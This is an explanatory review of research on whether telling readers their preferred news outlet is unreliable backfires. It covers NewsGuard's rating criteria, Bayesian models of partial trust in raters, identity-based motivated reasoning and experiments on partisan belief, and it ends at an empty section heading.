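# Telling people their preferred news source is unreliable: backfire effects and the design of fact-checking interfaces

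## What a backfire effect is and what else can happen

A backfire effect occurs when people who see a correction or warning end up believing the criticised claim, or trusting the criticised outlet, more than people who saw no correction or warning. The idea comes from research on individual false claims, beginning with a much-cited 2010 experiment on Iraqi weapons, and professional communicators often give it as a reason not to correct falsehoods at all. The same worry applies to telling readers that a news source they like is unreliable. Companies and researchers publish such judgements anyway, often as a source label, which is a rating of the whole outlet shown beside a link.

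Take an American who reads the liberal site Daily Kos every morning. In the spring of 2020 she installs a browser extension from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, and a red shield appears beside the site's links in her search results and social feeds. Red means "unreliable". Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, ran an experiment with the extension that year, and they list Daily Kos among the red-shield sites together with Gateway Pundit, on the right. Suppose that before the shield she would have said 80% of the site's stories were accurate, and that the evidence behind the shield would bring a careful, disinterested person down to 40%. She might do any of the following:

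- She comes down to about 40, which is full updating.
- She comes down to 65. This is partial updating: she moves towards the evidence, but less than the evidence warrants.
- She stays at 80, perhaps because she never noticed the shield. This is no change.
- She goes up to 90, and would not have done so without the shield. Only this is backfire.
- She decides that NewsGuard is biased or incompetent. This is turning against the rater, the rater being whoever judges the outlet, whether a person, an organisation, a crowd or a program.
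- She accepts the 40 and opens the site the next morning as usual, believing the rating while still using the outlet.

These overlap. A reader can conclude that NewsGuard is partisan and still come down to 65.

The 40 is the least certain number here, because working out what a rating warrants requires assumptions about how good the rater is and how much the reader already knew. A reader who has followed a site for ten years has her own evidence about it. Experimenters can usually show that people's views moved and by how much, but it is much harder to show that they moved too little.

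Loose definitions make it harder to tell backfire from other outcomes. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, a 2026 paper that still treats backfire as a hypothesis, describes it as people becoming "more entrenched" instead of updating, which could easily include a reader whose belief did not change. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) more strictly require belief to rise above a baseline. They also separate backfire from two outcomes that people often mistake for it, in which a correction works but less than hoped. One is belief regression, where people accept a correction and drift back later. The other is continued influence, where people go on reasoning from a claim after a credible correction. In an example from *Does truth matter to voters?*, participants read that police suspected Aboriginal Australians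 of a liquor store robbery, then read a retraction. Most could recall the retraction, but some still said the shop owner had trouble understanding the attackers because the attackers spoke an Aboriginal language.

### Four outcomes, measured separately

Researchers studying a Daily Kos reader could ask whether she believes a particular story on the site, how accurate she thinks the site is in general (its perceived reliability), or what she thinks of NewsGuard. They could also record whether she keeps reading the site (news demand). A single survey item about "trust" doesn't separate most of these outcomes, and one can change without the others.

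Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed people simulated Twitter feeds in which a news organisation retracted a false story. The retraction made beliefs about the story more accurate but lowered trust in the organisation. Researchers who measured only belief would have judged the retraction a success and missed the loss of trust.

The rater can also lose trust. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile with 1,472 participants in all. Political fact-checks reduced misperceptions, but people who read them trusted news less and saw the media as more biased than a control group did, especially when the fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their politics. Because the experiments measured trust in news generally, they don't necessarily show a loss of trust in the particular fact-checker. *People trust journalists less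 when they debunk misinformation*, a PsyPost news report on another study, describes a loss of trust in the journalist who does the debunking. Participants in that study had initially found the claims plausible, and one of the researchers doubted that people would mind seeing a claim debunked if they already rejected it.

None of this is backfire in the strict sense. A reader can think worse of the fact-checker and also believe the false claim less.

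News demand is the hardest outcome to measure with surveys, because people misremember what they read and may change their answers to look better. Aslett and colleagues therefore collected records of the websites that 968 participants actually visited. Separately, they surveyed 3,337 people about trust in the media and about popular true and false stories circulating at the time. With only the survey, they could not have distinguished a reader who rejects the label from one who accepts it and clicks anyway.

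### Why a backfire claim needs a control group

The table below gives four invented studies. In each, readers rate an outlet's reliability from 0 to 100 twice, a few weeks apart, and half of them see a warning in between. The effect of the warning is the change among warned readers minus the change among unwarned readers.

| Invented study | Warned readers | Unwarned readers | Effect of the warning | Correct reading |
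|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 → 64 | 60 → 66 | −2 | Slight move towards the warning |
| B | 60 → 55 | 60 → 60 | −5 | Move towards the warning, smaller than hoped |
| C | 60 → 66 | 60 → 60 | +6 | Backfire |
| D | 60 → 58 | 60 → 52 | +6 | Backfire |

In study A, warned readers trusted the outlet more than they had before, but so did everyone else, because the outlet broke a big story during those weeks. A researcher with no control group would mistake this for a backfire. In study D, the warning did backfire, making the outlet's readers trust it more than they otherwise would have. But a scandal lowered trust in the outlet over the same period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make the warning look modestly successful. In study B, the researchers hoped trust would fall by 20 points, and it fell by 5. That may be partial updating, but it isn't a backfire, because the warning didn't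 increase trust in the outlet.

Outside events are not the only reason for scores to drift. Survey answers are noisy, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, a pattern known as regression to the mean. If the average and the spread of answers stay the same, the expected second answer is

second answer = average + *r* × (first answer − average),

where *r* is the correlation between the two rounds. On a 0–10 scale with an average of 5, a person who first answers 1 will on average answer 3.4 the second time if *r* is 0.40, and 1.6 if *r* is 0.85. Nobody has told this person anything in the meantime. A correction that really lowers belief by a full point would still leave the noisy answer at 2.4, well above where it started, and it would look like backfire.

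The distortion runs the other way for loyal readers. A fan who first rates an outlet 9 will drop to 6.6 on the noisy question even without a warning, so an uncontrolled study of fans will tend to make the label look more effective than it is and may hide a real backfire.

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 388 and 532 American online workers rated 21 false claims and 21 true ones from 0 to 10, then rated them again three weeks later. One group learned after each claim whether it was true or false. The other group received no corrections, which showed how much ratings change on their own. No false claim backfired more in the corrected group than in the uncorrected group. The claims that appeared to backfire were mostly those that people rated inconsistently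 (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between a claim's consistency and its backfire rate). Only the second experiment assigned people to groups at random, but the two experiments had closely matching results. Both tested single claims, not news outlets that the participants read every day.

Averages can also hide a small group that does backfire, most likely the loyal readers of the criticised outlet. Researchers should name that group before collecting data. Swire-Thompson and colleagues noted in their 2020 review that backfire driven by a threatened worldview had appeared almost exclusively in subgroups, and that these subgroups differed between studies, as one would expect if the findings were noise.

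### How raters judge an outlet

How a label should affect a reader's opinion depends on the claim in the label. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine pass-or-fail criteria worth a total of 100 points.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
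| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

An analyst trained as a journalist assesses the site and drafts an explanation, which the company calls a Nutrition Label. If the site looks likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks its owner for comment. Editors, including at least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives, then review the draft. A site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable.

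In the 2020 experiment, a green shield marked sites scoring 60 or above, red marked lower scores, gray marked sites that host users' own posts, and gold marked satire. NewsGuard has since replaced red and green with the numerical score. Its *Note to Users* explains that the two colours hid the differences between scores and that red was never meant as "do not read". Both versions are verdict displays, which show the rater's conclusion. A self-evaluation display instead prompts readers to form or check their own judgement.

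The cutoff at 60 produces odd results. By the published weights, a site that fails only the two heaviest criteria, on false content and on responsible reporting, keeps exactly 60 points and is rated "Credible with Exceptions", though in practice it would probably fail on corrections or headlines as well. A site with no record of falsehood that publishes no corrections, mixes news with opinion, and conceals its owners, editors and writers scores 57.5 and is "unreliable". Fox News shows that a few points can change a site's category. Aslett and colleagues list it among the green shields, but *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) used ratings from September 2022, when it had 57.

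Researchers disagree on the cut-off for calling a site low-credibility. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025) counted a site as low-credibility only if it scored 30 or below. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) warn against two-way labels altogether.

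Raters agree more on how outlets rank than on which ones count as unreliable. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86, most of them strong. Yet 80% of the sites in one set scored below 0.60 on a common scale, compared with 29% in another, partly because the sets cover different sites. Ratings by lay crowds also track those of professional fact-checkers (*Friends as Sensors*, 2026), so ordinary people can do some of this work. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), language models roughly reproduced NewsGuard's ratings, but their errors varied with an outlet's political orientation, which is a problem if the ratings have to persuade partisans.

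Readers also can't judge a particular story's accuracy from its outlet's score alone. Microsoft tells users on a support page that NewsGuard's ratings cover entire sites, not specific articles. Lin and colleagues point out that low-rated sites often reprint accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press. A reader who sees a low score and still believes the story may therefore be right, and in that case researchers would be wrong to count her as having ignored the warning.

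Bias is also different from inaccuracy. The *New York Times*, in Lin and colleagues' example, can lean left and still get its facts right. NewsGuard checks factual statements in opinion pieces but does not mark a site down for the opinions, although it can deduct 12.5 points for one-sided story selection that the site does not disclose. Media Bias/Fact Check, another widely used rater, openly combines bias and accuracy in its credibility score. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rubric, which awards up to four points for factual reporting and up to three for lack of bias. An outlet with the top factual grade and a plain "Left" or "Right" rating earns five points from those two items, the same as one rated "Mostly Factual" and "Least Biased". A partisan told that a congenial outlet (one that shares their politics) has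 only medium credibility on this scale could fairly reply that the rater is penalising its politics.

The charge of bias is weaker against NewsGuard. Lühring and colleagues studied its ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries, and their institute's summary, Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), reports no evidence of bias against conservative outlets. It attributes the low scores of right-leaning American sites to missing editorial practices and poor transparency. This supports how NewsGuard applies its criteria, but it won't persuade a reader who rejects the criteria. Because right-leaning sites score lower, American conservatives probably see warnings about outlets they favor more often than liberals do, so a partisan gap in reactions may partly reflect who gets warned.

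Some outlets have turned against the organization that rated them. The conservative broadcaster Newsmax objected to its NewsGuard rating. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which firmly sides with NewsGuard, reports that the Federal Trade Commission then went after NewsGuard, which sued. By October 2026 the case had reached a federal appeals court in Washington, where judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm that the commission's investigation and an advertising merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. In any new study of NewsGuard labels with American readers, some participants will know NewsGuard from this dispute.

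## Theories of why people reject criticism of an outlet they trust

A Newsmax viewer who hears about the channel's poor NewsGuard rating must judge both whether the channel is unreliable and whether the company that rated it is honest. Someone who judges both by the ordinary rules of probability may discount most of the warning and lose trust in the rater. If she has one particular suspicion about the rater, she may even trust the channel more. Other researchers attribute the same reactions to what readers want, since people may protect their political side or simply enjoy news that agrees with them. The difference matters for label design because a reader who doubts the rater might respond to evidence of its honesty, while a reader who is protecting her party probably won't.

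### Doubting the rater as well as the outlet

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. To use it on a red shield, a reader has to know how often the rater gives red shields to unreliable outlets and how often to reliable ones. The rater can publish those figures, but readers may not believe them. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, work out how a reader should update if she only partly believes them:

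p(ω | s) ∝ [τσ(s | ω) + (1 − τ)ρ(s | ω)] p(ω)

- ω is the state of the world, here either "the outlet is unreliable" or "the outlet is reliable".
- s is the signal, here the rater's verdict.
- p(ω) is how probable the reader thought that state was before the verdict (her prior).
- σ(s | ω) is the probability of that verdict, in that state, if the rater works as advertised.
- ρ(s | ω) is the probability of the same verdict if the reader's alternative theory of the rater is right, for example that the rater is a political opponent of the outlet.
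- τ is her trust in the rater, the probability from 0 to 1 that the rater works as advertised.
- p(ω | s) is her belief after the verdict. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": she works out the right-hand side for each state, then divides by the total so that the two beliefs add up to 1.

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of the official description of the rater and the suspicious one. If τ is 1, the suspicious description drops out and the formula becomes Bayes' rule.

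Noor and Yang derive the formula by keeping all the conditions that define a Bayesian except one, which amounts to complete trust in the source. Under that condition, only the ratio of the probabilities matters, not how rare the signal is. They illustrate incomplete trust with a text message asking for money, apparently from a sibling. The request is probably genuine if the sibling texts all the time, but it looks like a scam if the sibling hardly ever texts. A reader who has never seen a serious critic fault her newspaper may be just as suspicious when one does. Incomplete trust also seems to be normal. In an experiment by Hu (2026) that Noor and Yang cite, 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in how the information had been generated.

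In 2006 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modelled media bias by assuming that readers care only about accuracy but don't know how accurate each outlet is. Such readers judge an outlet partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. Noor and Yang credit them with using Bayes' rule in this way, and with noticing that this leads to a kind of confirmation bias.

A reader can come to trust an outlet that agrees with her without making any error of reasoning. In an invented example, a good outlet gets 90% of its stories right, a poor one gets 50% right, and she thinks her outlet is equally likely to be either. She is 80% sure of some fact, and the outlet reports it. A good outlet would have done so with probability 0.74 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a poor one with probability 0.5, so her belief that the outlet is good rises to 0.60. If the outlet had reported the opposite,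 her belief would have fallen to 0.34. After five stories on unrelated subjects that each matched her beliefs to the same degree, it would be 0.88. A reader with the opposite convictions would reach the opposite opinion of the same outlet by equally sound reasoning. Partisans may therefore have good reasons, given their beliefs, to trust a congenial outlet before any warning arrives.

### A worked example

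Suppose a rater calls a reader's outlet unreliable. Before the verdict, she thought there was a 0.20 chance that the outlet was unreliable and a 0.8 chance that the rater was honest rather than hostile. An honest rater would call the outlet unreliable with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. A hostile rater would call it unreliable with probability 0.9 either way.

If the outlet is unreliable, the probability of that verdict is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.90. Multiplying this by her prior of 0.20 gives 0.180. If the outlet is reliable, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and multiplying this by 0.80 gives 0.208. Her new probability that the outlet is unreliable is 0.180 ÷ (0.180 + 0.208), or about 0.46.

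The verdict also changes her trust in the rater. Given her prior, she expects an honest rater to condemn the outlet with probability 0.26 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) and a hostile one to do so with probability 0.9. Her trust therefore falls from 0.8 to (0.8 × 0.26) ÷ (0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 0.54. In general, as Noor and Yang show, trust in the rater rises only if the reader would have considered the verdict more likely from an honest rater than from the alternative.

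| Trust in the rater before | Belief that the outlet is unreliable, after the verdict (0.20 before) | Trust in the rater after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

A reader whose initial trust in the rater is 0.3 barely changes her view of the outlet and loses almost all her trust in the rater. An experimenter who assumed that everyone should reach 0.69 would classify her as stubborn, even though she followed the rule exactly.

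Confidence in the outlet has a similar effect, because the less a reader expects criticism of it, the more that criticism lowers her trust in the critic. If a fan sees a 0.05 chance that the outlet is unreliable and her trust in the rater is 0.8, a rating of "unreliable" raises the first figure to 0.15 and lowers the second to 0.38.

An outlet with a devoted audience can probably blunt a bad rating in advance by telling that audience the rater is partisan, without persuading anyone that the specific criticisms are wrong. Noor and Yang describe a person who hears several competing accounts of a source and combines them, weighting each by how much she trusts it. The outlet's claim about the rater is one such account, and its audience already trusts the outlet.

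Praise from a rater is more informative than criticism if the reader suspects the rater of being hostile to the outlet. If the rater in the example calls the outlet reliable, the reader whose trust in the rater is 0.3 lowers her belief that the outlet is unreliable from 0.20 to 0.07, a much larger change than the rise to 0.25 that criticism produced. Her trust in the rater rises to 0.76, because a hostile rater would seldom praise the outlet.

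### When a warning should raise trust in the outlet

None of these readers shows a backfire effect, however little she trusts the rater. The hostile rater in the example condemns good and bad outlets equally often, so its verdict carries no information. Noor and Yang prove that when the alternative to a trustworthy rater is an uninformative one like this, the reader's belief always ends up between her prior and the belief she would have reached with full trust. She updates partially, or not at all if she has no trust in the rater.

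For backfire to be rational, the reader must think that, all things considered, the label is likelier for a reliable outlet than for an unreliable one. Writing U for unreliable and R for reliable, her belief that the outlet is unreliable falls when

τσ(s | U) + (1 − τ)ρ(s | U) < τσ(s | R) + (1 − τ)ρ(s | R).

Suppose she now suspects a different sort of hostile rater, who condemns reliable outlets with probability 0.9 and unreliable ones with probability 0.3. The honest rater still condemns unreliable outlets with probability 0.9 and reliable ones with probability 0.1. Criticism then backfires when 0.9τ + 0.3(1 − τ) < 0.1τ + 0.9(1 − τ), which simplifies to τ < 3/7, or about 0.43. If her trust is 0.3, her belief that the outlet is unreliable falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Her prior does not appear in the condition, so criticism begins to backfire at the same level of trust for casual and devoted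 readers, although by different amounts.

Backfire requires a much stronger suspicion than ordinary distrust. A conservative who thinks NewsGuard marks down every conservative site has no reason to trust a marked-down site more. She would have a reason only if she thought NewsGuard marked down truthful sites and spared untruthful ones. Under a milder version of that theory, backfire requires much lower trust in the rater. If the hostile rater condemned unreliable outlets with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3, trust would have to be below 1/9. Noor and Yang allow for backfire in their model but exclude it from much of their later analysis. The rational account therefore predicts a great deal of partial updating and very little backfire, with the backfire mostly among people who believe that the rater is suppressing the truth.

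"Rational" here describes only how the reader moves from her starting beliefs to her final ones. She may start with a paranoid view of the rater, and the formula doesn't limit how paranoid it can be. If researchers can choose ρ after seeing her reaction, the formula can fit almost any response to a single label, so it is a weak explanation unless someone has measured what readers think of the rater before they see the label.

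### Loyalty and enjoyment

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants to be true. Van Bavel and Pereira, in *The partisan brain*, an article in press in 2018, trace it to membership of a political party. In their identity-based model, people assign a value to holding accurate beliefs and set it against the other things that their beliefs do for them:

V = w₁Accuracy − Σ(w₂Belonging + w₃Epistemic + w₄Existential + w₅Status + w₆System + w₇Moral + … )

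In one model, how much a person values an accurate belief in a given situation depends on the weights of her goals, which vary between people and occasions. Besides accuracy, one goal is certainty, and most of the others are benefits that people get from a party, such as company, status and a set of moral values. If accuracy outweighs the other goals, the person tries to get the facts right. Otherwise she adopts her party's belief, which may be true. Scientists, jurors and investigative journalists belong to groups that reward accuracy, so their other goals add to the accuracy goal instead of subtracting from it.

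If the Daily Kos reader's friends share the site's stories every day, she would lose some common ground with them by accepting the red shield, while being wrong about the site would barely affect her daily life. Van Bavel and Pereira expect her to dismiss the source of the criticism or argue against the evidence, and they think giving her more facts would help little. They suspect that strongly committed partisans will often become more committed when confronted with a failure of their party or leader. They cite a well-known case study of a doomsday cult whose members did so after the world failed to end. A party member reading a rating faces a much smaller disappointment, so the case study is an analogy and not evidence about news.

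The model also allows for people who accept a correction without changing their behaviour. Correcting Trump supporters' mistaken favourable beliefs about him removed the beliefs without reducing their support, and Van Bavel and Pereira take this as a sign that factual belief is only one part of political preference. Someone who agrees that her favourite site is unreliable and still reads it would fit the same pattern. *Updating the identity-based model of belief* (Van Bavel, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) keeps the central claim that identity goals can override accuracy goals. The equation's main weakness is that its weights have no specified values, so it predicts the direction of loyalty's effect but not how many readers will reject the evidence because of it.

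*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers are motivated by enjoyment rather than loyalty. They have a taste for belief confirmation, meaning they enjoy news that agrees with what they already think, regardless of its accuracy. Newspapers in the model cater to that taste by slanting stories through omission. For example, two papers could slant a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3% in opposite directions without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" over a picture of a line for benefits, and the other runs "Turnaround in Sight" and quotes an optimistic stock strategist.

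A reader's satisfaction with a paper, in slightly simplified notation, is

U = u − c·s² − k·(n − b)² − P,

where u is the basic value of reading a paper, s is the amount of slant, c is how much the reader dislikes slant, n is the news as printed, b is what the reader believes, k is her taste for confirmation and P is the price. A reader with k = 0 cares only about accuracy. For everyone else, the paper that suits her best prints a weighted average of her belief and the true data. If c and k are equal, it prints the halfway point.

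The table shows this calculation for true data at 0, a reader whose belief is at 10, and c = 1. Each entry is the amount subtracted from the reader's satisfaction, ignoring price, so lower is better.

| What the paper prints | Reader who wants only accuracy (k = 0) | Reader who also wants confirmation (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The straight data (0) | 0 | 100 |
| Slanted towards her (5) | 25 | 50 |
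| Slanted away from her (−5) | 25 | 250 |
| Slanted past her own view (12) | 144 | 148 |

If each reader is told that a paper she thought was straight slants by 5 in her direction, the accuracy-minded reader will like it less, while the other will like it more and may renew her subscription because of the warning. In the model, readers know each paper's slant before they buy, so their choice doesn't depend on a mistake that a label could correct.

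She tolerates slant only up to a point. In the last row, the slant is so heavy that she would be better off with the straight data, and Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that even biased readers dislike blatant slanting. The newspapers in their model also never invent facts, whereas NewsGuard's most heavily weighted criterion concerns false content. A warning that a site makes things up may therefore put off readers who would ignore a warning about one-sidedness.

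Competition doesn't remove slant in this model. When readers all share a belief, two rival newspapers slant exactly as much as a monopolist would, but charge less. When readers disagree, the two papers move apart to avoid a price war, and each slants towards a point 1.5 times as far from the centre as its most extreme readers. An outlet can therefore be more extreme than anyone who reads it, so a researcher can't infer from a low rating that the audience believes what the outlet prints. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that a conscientious person who read both papers could fill in what each had left out.

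Loyalty to one's own side can conflict with the desire to have one's beliefs confirmed. In *Identity concerns drive belief*, Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023) distinguish the wish to believe good things about one's own party, and bad things about the other, from the preference for news that fits one's existing stereotypes. A Democrat who thinks all politicians are crooks would find a story about a corrupt Democrat believable but unwelcome. Similarly, someone who assumes that every news organisation lies would not be surprised by a red shield on her own side's site, but might still resent it out of loyalty.

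### Where the accounts agree and where they part

Most of what an ordinary label study could observe is consistent with both loyalty to an outlet and careful reasoning about its accuracy. Partisans read congenial outlets, discount criticism of them and think less of the critic, but a careful reader with a high opinion of the outlet and a low opinion of the rater would do the same. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) notes that disagreement between two people at one moment is hard to interpret, because they may have started with different beliefs or followed different media. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) adds that theories of belief confirmation often predict the same behaviour as Bayesian learning about which outlets are accurate.

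The critic's identity doesn't help distinguish the accounts either. Van Bavel and Pereira recommend finding a trusted messenger from the audience's own party, because people are less defensive when a fellow member criticizes their group. They attribute this to the critic's intentions, which seem constructive. But a fellow conservative who faults a conservative site is also less likely to be hostile to it, so a Bayesian reader would listen to her for that reason alone.

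In one study that Van Bavel and Pereira describe, people who were good with numbers solved a problem about crime and handgun bans correctly when the answer suited their politics, but did no better than others when it didn't. This looks like motivated reasoning, but it isn't conclusive, because a person with good grounds for a belief also has some reason to recheck a calculation that contradicts it and accept one that agrees with it.

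The accounts lead to different predictions about demand for news when readers know which way an outlet leans. If people want only accuracy, learning of a bias should reduce demand whichever side it favours. If they also want confirmation, a bias in their favour should reduce demand less than a bias against them. Chopra and colleagues found this asymmetry when they told American voters about the *Boston Herald*'s selective reporting. Readers could still be acting rationally, because someone without time to read everything may pick an outlet that shares her priorities and trust it to tell her what someone like her needs to know. Few of the participants gave that as their reason, but people don't always know or admit why they read something.

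The experiment in *The Fake News Effect* separates the accounts in another way. It gives people a message from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source and tests whether their trust in the source changes anyway. Paying people for correct answers also helps separate the accounts, and Van Bavel and Pereira cite evidence that it reduces partisan bias. People who were already giving their honest best guess would have little to change, so the reduction suggests that some partisan answers are expressions of support for a side.

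The trust formula suggests another test for labels. If a red label raises a Bayesian reader's trust in an outlet, a green label from the same rater must lower it, because her beliefs, averaged over the verdicts she thinks possible, must equal her prior. In the backfire example, a green label would raise her belief that the outlet is unreliable from 0.20 to 0.28. A loyal reader, by contrast, would presumably welcome the praise. An experimenter who found that red labels backfire could therefore check whether green labels lower trust.

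The other test concerns the rater's record. The reader who trusts the rater at only 0.3, and suspects it of general hostility to her side, first sees it condemn an opposing outlet that she is 90% sure is unreliable. If an honest rater is equally accurate about both sides, and a hostile one would condemn an opposing outlet only 10% of the time, her trust rises to 0.78. When the rater then condemns her own outlet, her belief that the outlet is unreliable reaches 0.45, compared with 0.25 without the earlier verdict. If readers protect their side whatever the rater's record, showing them even-handed ratings should achieve much less.

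Some evidence, all of it incomplete, supports an identity explanation. Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, ran survey experiments with about 6,500 American adults, some of whom read an argument for joining a trans-Pacific trade agreement. When the message also took a position on abortion that the reader opposed, support for the agreement was 13 percentage points lower than when the argument came alone, and about 11 points lower than among people who had read nothing, which is a backfire. An argument against the agreement still persuaded people when it came with an abortion stance they opposed, but much less. Adding an abortion stance the reader shared had no measurable effect in either case. Bonomi argues that if people were simply using the abortion stance to decide whom to trust, a shared stance should have helped about as much as an opposed one hurt, and concludes that people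 were distancing themselves from a speaker they found morally objectionable.

The lopsided result does not entirely rule out trust as an explanation. If people already trust an unknown speaker a good deal, agreement can raise that trust only a little, while disagreement can lower it a lot. Rational backfire is also more likely with policy advice than with a reliability rating. An opponent's favourite trade deal may well be bad for the reader, whereas few people have reason to think that a rater prefers outlets that get things wrong. Still, if a rater took sides on abortion, conservatives and liberals would probably read its labels differently.

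*Novel Social Identities Shape Belief in True and False Information* reports three experiments that removed politics by assigning 1,459 participants to arbitrary groups, so nobody had any history with the members of either group. People still trusted members of their own group more and believed more of the statements those members endorsed. Making participants feel socially excluded reduced their belief in statements the other group endorsed but didn't change their belief in those their own group endorsed. Differences in earlier experience can't easily explain these results, but the effect does seem to have worked through trust in the person endorsing each statement.

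Motives and Bayesian updating may therefore operate in the same reader. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little 2019) models people who want to reach a certain conclusion about a politician and whose beliefs about related matters, including the quality and bias of newspapers, shift to make that conclusion plausible. A voter who needs to think well of her party's leader would find it convenient to believe that a critical rater is biased. In Noor and Yang's formula, her wishes have lowered τ. She could then apply the formula correctly and respond to a single label just as someone would who had always had good reasons to distrust the rater.

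## Experiments on party identity and belief in false news

American Democrats and Republicans disagree about which news stories are true, and each side tends to believe stories that favor it. Party loyalty may explain this, but a Democrat may also believe a false story accusing a Republican of corruption because everything else she has read makes it plausible, or because she never considered whether it was true.

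A gap in belief between the parties doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose two readers care only about accuracy. One thinks there is a 60% chance that a certain official took bribes, and the other thinks 20%. Both then read about the bribes in a newspaper that they agree is three times as likely to print the story if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the first reader should now be 82% sure and the second 43%. They are almost as far apart as before, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

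Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two standard experimental designs often change more than participants' motives. In Outcome Switching, participants read about a study whose method is always the same but whose conclusion either pleases or displeases their party. In Party Cues, either a friendly or an unfriendly source endorses the same information. An unwelcome conclusion is usually also one the participant finds implausible, and a friendly source is usually one she considers honest. To isolate the effect of party loyalty, an experiment has to vary what people would like to be true without varying what they have reason to believe.

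### Messages that carry no information

Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* builds each message around the participant's own guess. One question gives the American murder and manslaughter rate before Barack Obama became president (54 per million in 2008) and asks for the rate in 2016. Participants give their median guess, the number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They are then told that the true answer is higher or lower than their guess. The message comes from a randomly chosen source, either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. Participants don't know which source they have, and they estimate the chance that it is True News.

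A person who follows Bayes' rule learns nothing about the source from this message. By her own account the answer is as likely to lie above her guess as below it, so she expects True News to say "greater" half the time, and Fake News as well. If p is the chance she gave to True News beforehand, then

P(True News | "greater") = ½p ÷ [½p + ½(1 − p)] = p,

and the sum for "less" is the same. Her prior beliefs about crime drop out, whatever they were. So do common errors such as giving new evidence too little weight, because there is no evidence here to misjudge. A Republican who would like Obama's record on crime to look bad may still find "greater" more believable. Thaler represents this by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

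log-odds after = log-odds before + φ × (appeal of the message if true − appeal if false),

where φ measures how far a person's wishes affect her reasoning and equals zero for a Bayesian.

The experiment ran in June 2018 with 987 American online workers, who answered questions on nine political topics, including gun laws, climate change and racial discrimination. Better answers raised their chance of a $10 bonus, so favouring their party lowered it. On average, they thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one that didn't. The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics. Ratings of messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people overrated messages that suited their party and underrated those that didn't. The gap was about 4 points for people who felt almost equally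 warm towards the two parties, and about 14 for those who rated them as far apart as the scale allowed. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics, by 6 points, because wishful thinking had already biased their guesses. Someone who wants the answer to be high, and so guesses too high, is told by True News that it is lower, which she doesn't want to believe, and by Fake News that it is higher. On neutral topics, people did not favour Fake News.

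Participants may have been expressing support for their party without believing their own answers. To check, Thaler had half of them guess again after seeing the message. Someone who only wanted to support her party would have done so in her first guess and had no reason to move it further. But participants followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones, and this difference nearly disappeared once Thaler controlled for how likely they had thought each message was to be true. This suggests that they followed welcome messages more often because they trusted them more.

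A harder objection, based on the formula for incomplete trust, is that participants may have ignored the instructions and taken "Fake News" to mean a source biased against their party. If they expected it to send the unwelcome message 59% of the time instead of half the time, Bayes' rule alone would produce the whole 9-point gap. Participants who read the term that way should have learned more from welcome messages than from unwelcome ones they rated equally likely to be true. Thaler found no clear sign of this, but he concedes that the data are too imprecise to rule out that some participants did read it that way.

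If the result is right, political wishes do affect trust in news, but only modestly. A 9-point gap centred on 50% is equivalent to giving each side an extra piece of evidence, with odds of about 6 to 5, for the answer it prefers. In the worked example of the red label, a reader who trusted the rater completely went from a 0.20 to a 0.69 chance that her outlet was unreliable. A wish of average strength in Thaler's experiment would have reduced the 0.69 to 0.65, and a wish as strong as that of the most committed partisans would have reduced it to 0.63. Distrust of the rater had a much larger effect, since the reader with trust of 0.3 reached only 0.25. The effect of political wishes could be larger for a site people have read for ten years, because they may be more attached to it than to a murder statistic.

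### Reading as a partisan and arguing as one

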